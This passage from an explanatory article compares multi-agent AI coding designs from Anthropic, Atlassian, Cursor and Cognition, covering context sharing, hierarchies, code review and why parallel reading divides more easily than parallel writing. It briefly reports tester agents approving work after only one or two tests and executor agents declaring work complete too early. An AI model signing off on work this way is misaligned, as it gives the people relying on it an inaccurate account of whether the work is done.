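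Garg had assumed that sub-agents would inherit the packages of coding or design guidance he loaded into the manager's context, but in a later session he found that they started without them. He first considered making the manager ask for approval before starting any sub-agent, but he expected that he would soon approve such requests without reading them. He decided the real problem was that the manager lacked the information that sub-agents don't inherit guidance. The manager now names the relevant guidance in each brief and tells the sub-agent where to find the file. This adds only a few words to the manager's context, but the sub-agent has to read the guidance itself.

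Anthropic's later guidance includes much the same rule as cognitive locality. Anthropic recommends that the agent that writes a feature also write its tests, because it already knows why the code works as it does. In one experiment, Anthropic divided software development among a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer, and these agents used more tokens on coordination than on the work. Anthropic's Claude Code documentation nevertheless recommends a similar chain of sub-agents.

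Atlassian describes a set-up that divides work by role, with a main agent above specialists for jobs such as documentation and checking code before it is saved to the repository. The checks suit a separate agent because code either passes or fails them. Documentation is less suitable because in this set-up it includes records of why developers made particular design decisions, and the specialist can learn those reasons only from what the main agent passes on.

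Testing is the exception to Anthropic's rule when the tester needs only the requirements and the finished product. Anthropic recommends a separate agent for this, but finds that such agents often approve the work after it passes just one or two tests. It advises explicitly telling them to run the full set of tests and to try inputs that should fail. It says more capable managers, such as Claude Opus 4.5, can increasingly judge the work themselves.

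### Large programming projects

Cursor, which makes programming tools, developed its own hierarchy of agents for projects too large for one agent. Cursor describes one version as having four roles. A planner decided on the approach and what the agents had to deliver. An executor took sole responsibility for carrying out the plan and gave tasks to workers. When the executor finished, an independent judge decided whether the job was complete or needed another round.

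Cursor reports that these roles resolved many coordination problems. The single executor was responsible for the whole result, which agents may neglect when each has only its own task. The judge helped because an executor that has directed the work for hours may declare it complete too early. But the judge could only start another round after the executor had finished, so it could not stop workers from building on a bad decision before then.

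Planning came first and judging came last, and the work between them was split into two tiers, the executor and its workers. Cursor later adopted a more flexible tree that grows to suit the task, with cheaper and faster models generally doing the work at the ends of the branches. The company has used this design to build a browser, solve mathematical problems, speed up code for graphics processors, and find and fix security flaws in open-source software.

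Cursor's argument for the tree is again about context. A single agent has to work through every branch of the task, so while it works on one detail, it must also keep in context the larger parts that the detail belongs to, where it is in the task, and the overall goal. In a tree, an agent higher up can keep track of the goal while a worker handles the detail.

How well this works depends on what information each branch needs about the others. Agents that look for unrelated security flaws can work almost independently. A browser is much harder to divide, because the parts that read, arrange and draw a page must use compatible descriptions of it. Cursor's agents built one, which shows that a hierarchy can handle such a project, but not that it did so better or more cheaply than one agent would have.

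In the Latent Space interview, however, Cognition said that a single Devin, managing its own context and left to run for long enough, rebuilt a system like Windows. Neither company tried both designs on the same project, and Cognition did not publish a measure of how complete its system was. The two projects therefore show only that very large programs do not always require a hierarchy.

Cognition also tested what happens when agents keep adding to a program without review. It tried to build products it expected to sell, and merged every change automatically. With the best models of December 2025, this worked for about two weeks. By then, changing the colour of a button could require finding ten separate versions of the button, one of them in a slightly different shade. The developers decided they needed code review to keep the program manageable.

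This could have happened even if every change was correct. An agent that doesn't know a button already exists can write a new one that works, and the new button will pass its tests and any review that looks only at the latest change. The harm appears later, when another agent has to change all the buttons at once. Newer models might last longer than two weeks, but writing better code in each change would not solve the problem unless the agents also found and reused existing code.

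Murray has seen a similar pattern among his clients, where agents copy the habits of whichever engineer checks the code least. He recommends regular clean-ups to find duplicated code. The interviewer, Shawn Wang, known as Swyx, suggests fixing the boundaries between modules and requiring a person to approve any change to them, while leaving agents free to work inside each module. This reduces the number of decisions that every agent has to know about, but someone has to choose good boundaries before the agents start.

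### Reading and writing

In most of these accounts, delegation works best for reading. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, argues that reading is easier to do in parallel than writing, because agents that write at the same time must tell each other about their decisions, and then someone has to merge the results. It cites Anthropic's Research feature as an example, where sub-agents search but don't each write a section of the answer.

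A calculation shows how quickly the difference can grow. Suppose 20 sub-agents each read one document, and each has a 3 per cent chance of missing something important. On average, 0.6 findings go missing, and the other findings are still usable. Now suppose that 20 sub-agents each write one part of a program, and any two parts have a 3 per cent chance of conflicting. With n parts there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the average number of conflicts is

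0.03 × n(n − 1)/2

The expected number of conflicts is 5.7 for 20 parts and 23.4 for 40. Doubling the number of documents only doubles the expected number of missed findings.

In most programs, not every part can conflict with every other. If the 20 parts form a chain and each has to fit only its neighbours, there are 19 boundaries instead of 190 pairs, and the average number of conflicts falls to 0.57. This is why Anthropic allows separate agents to write the visible part of a website and the server behind it, if they start with a precise agreement about the data that passes between them. The agreement settles decisions that both agents would otherwise make separately.

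Conflicts between sub-agents are also easier to repair when the sub-agents only read. If two of them return different dates for the same event, the manager can open both sources or ask a third sub-agent before it writes anything. Yan notes that the manager must still settle the disagreement without having seen what the sub-agents saw. Repair takes more work if two sub-agents have each written a thousand lines of code around different date formats, because at least one of them has to change code that already works on its own.

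However, some reading tasks are hard to divide, and some writing tasks are easy to divide. Sub-agents that each read only some of the witness statements in the earlier example could miss a contradiction between the statements. But if the task is to replace the icons on 50 independent pages, and the manager has already chosen the replacement for each icon, a sub-agent that changes one page needs to know almost nothing about the other 49.
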